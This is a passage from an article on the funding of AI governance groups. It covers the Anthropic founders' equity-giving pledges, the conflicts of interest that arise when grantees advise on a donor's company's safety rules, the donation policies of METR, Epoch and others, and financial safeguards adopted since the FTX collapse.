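The Future Fund's grantees did not lose this money. Alameda bought the shares as an investment four months before the fund opened, and the shares were never an endowment for it. If FTX had survived, its owners might have given some of the profit to charity, but they had not promised it to anyone. FTX's customers also had a better claim to any gain than the grantees did.

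### Giving by Anthropic's founders and staff

People at Anthropic may become larger donors than Bankman-Fried ever was. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. In early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledge at about $37.8 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued it at $112 billion at the offering price. The pledge roughly tripled in value in nine months because the share price rose. If the founders gave away 1 percent of the $112 billion each year, they would be giving slightly more than Coefficient expected to spend on AI in 2026.

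Anthropic also planned to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at its $1.5 trillion valuation, into a public benefit fund. An NDTV report on the founders' promise quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that staff had pledged shares worth billions. The company matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors included a large non-cash charge for this matching.

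Little of this wealth was ready to spend by December 2026. Pollard reported that many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring. Fortune (2026) noted that most signers of the Giving Pledge, an earlier promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth, had not yet fulfilled it. No public total exists for what Anthropic's founders and staff gave to AI governance groups in 2025 or 2026. Some of Longview's growth may have come from them, but its published totals do not identify the donors.

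This money is probably safer than FTX's. Anthropic has a real product and revenue, and Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of shares that employees had earned legitimately, even if the whole industry collapsed. A grantee would then lose future grants but could normally keep what it had received.

Future grants could still disappear all at once. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders make separate decisions, but both hold shares in AI companies, so a fall in AI stocks would shrink both their budgets. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, but the stake's value still depends on Anthropic's share price. Something similar happened in 2022, when FTX failed and Open Philanthropy's assets shrank.

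### Advising on rules for a donor's company

The new money also creates a conflict of interest. In 2025, GovAI's researchers advised AI companies on their safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if its models become too dangerous. They also studied how outsiders could check that companies kept their commitments. If GovAI accepted money from a founder of one of those companies, it would be advising on rules that could affect its donor's wealth. Its earlier policy of refusing money from private companies would not necessarily rule out a personal gift from a company's part-owner.

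Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and led the 2026 revision of its safety policy, which requires external reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. He pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profits that might do the reviewing.

Transformer found that these groups had very different rules:

- METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality.
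- The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Transformer's publisher, refuses money from leading AI companies and does not currently accept personal gifts from their employees.
- Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies.
- The Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees.

Strict rules have a cost. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's expected share of AI safety funding in 2026 rises from 56 to about 65 percent. A group that refuses money from AI wealth may therefore end up more dependent on Coefficient, which some critics do not consider independent either. Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, accused it of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests." Coefficient told Transformer that it was increasingly working with donors beyond Good Ventures, which does not really answer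 Elmore. (Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, as the article disclosed.)

An Anthropic donor would not necessarily want weaker rules. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First, a group supporting congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Leading the Future, an opposing super PAC, planned to spend $125 million that year. The more likely problem is that donors will support rules Anthropic finds acceptable and neglect proposals to pause or slow AI development. Opponents could then dismiss even sound proposals as Anthropic's lobbying.

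Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a harsh critic of effective altruism, was more hopeful. He expected Anthropic's employees to mostly keep their promises, and said he would be "very enthusiastic" if they used the money to improve their own industry. He also warned that paying people to hold you accountable is risky unless the whole industry faces the same accountability.

### Safeguards since FTX

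Legal separation from other projects and their donors is the clearest improvement. GovAI finished leaving Effective Ventures in 2024 and now has its own American charity, a British subsidiary and a formal board. It completed its first independent audit in 2025 and later hired a general counsel. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy left when the formal board replaced the advisory board, which made GovAI a little more independent of its largest donor.

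A few written commitments became longer, such as the two- and three-year grants to GovAI. But Future Fund grantees also had multi-year promises, which didn't help them once the fund could not pay. Paying grants up front would solve that problem but expose more money to a clawback if the donor turned out to be a fraud. Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions give the length of the GovAI grants but not the payment dates.

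There is less evidence on whether governance groups check their donors' finances. No group is known to have published a procedure for testing whether a large donor's fortune is sound. METR's rules limit a donor's influence over it but don't protect it if a donor becomes insolvent.

Reserves would help an organization regardless of why a donor failed. GovAI would need about $5 million in the bank to replace Coefficient's estimated share for a year, or about $6 million to cover all its costs for six months. Its annual reports for 2024 and 2025 give no figure for reserves.
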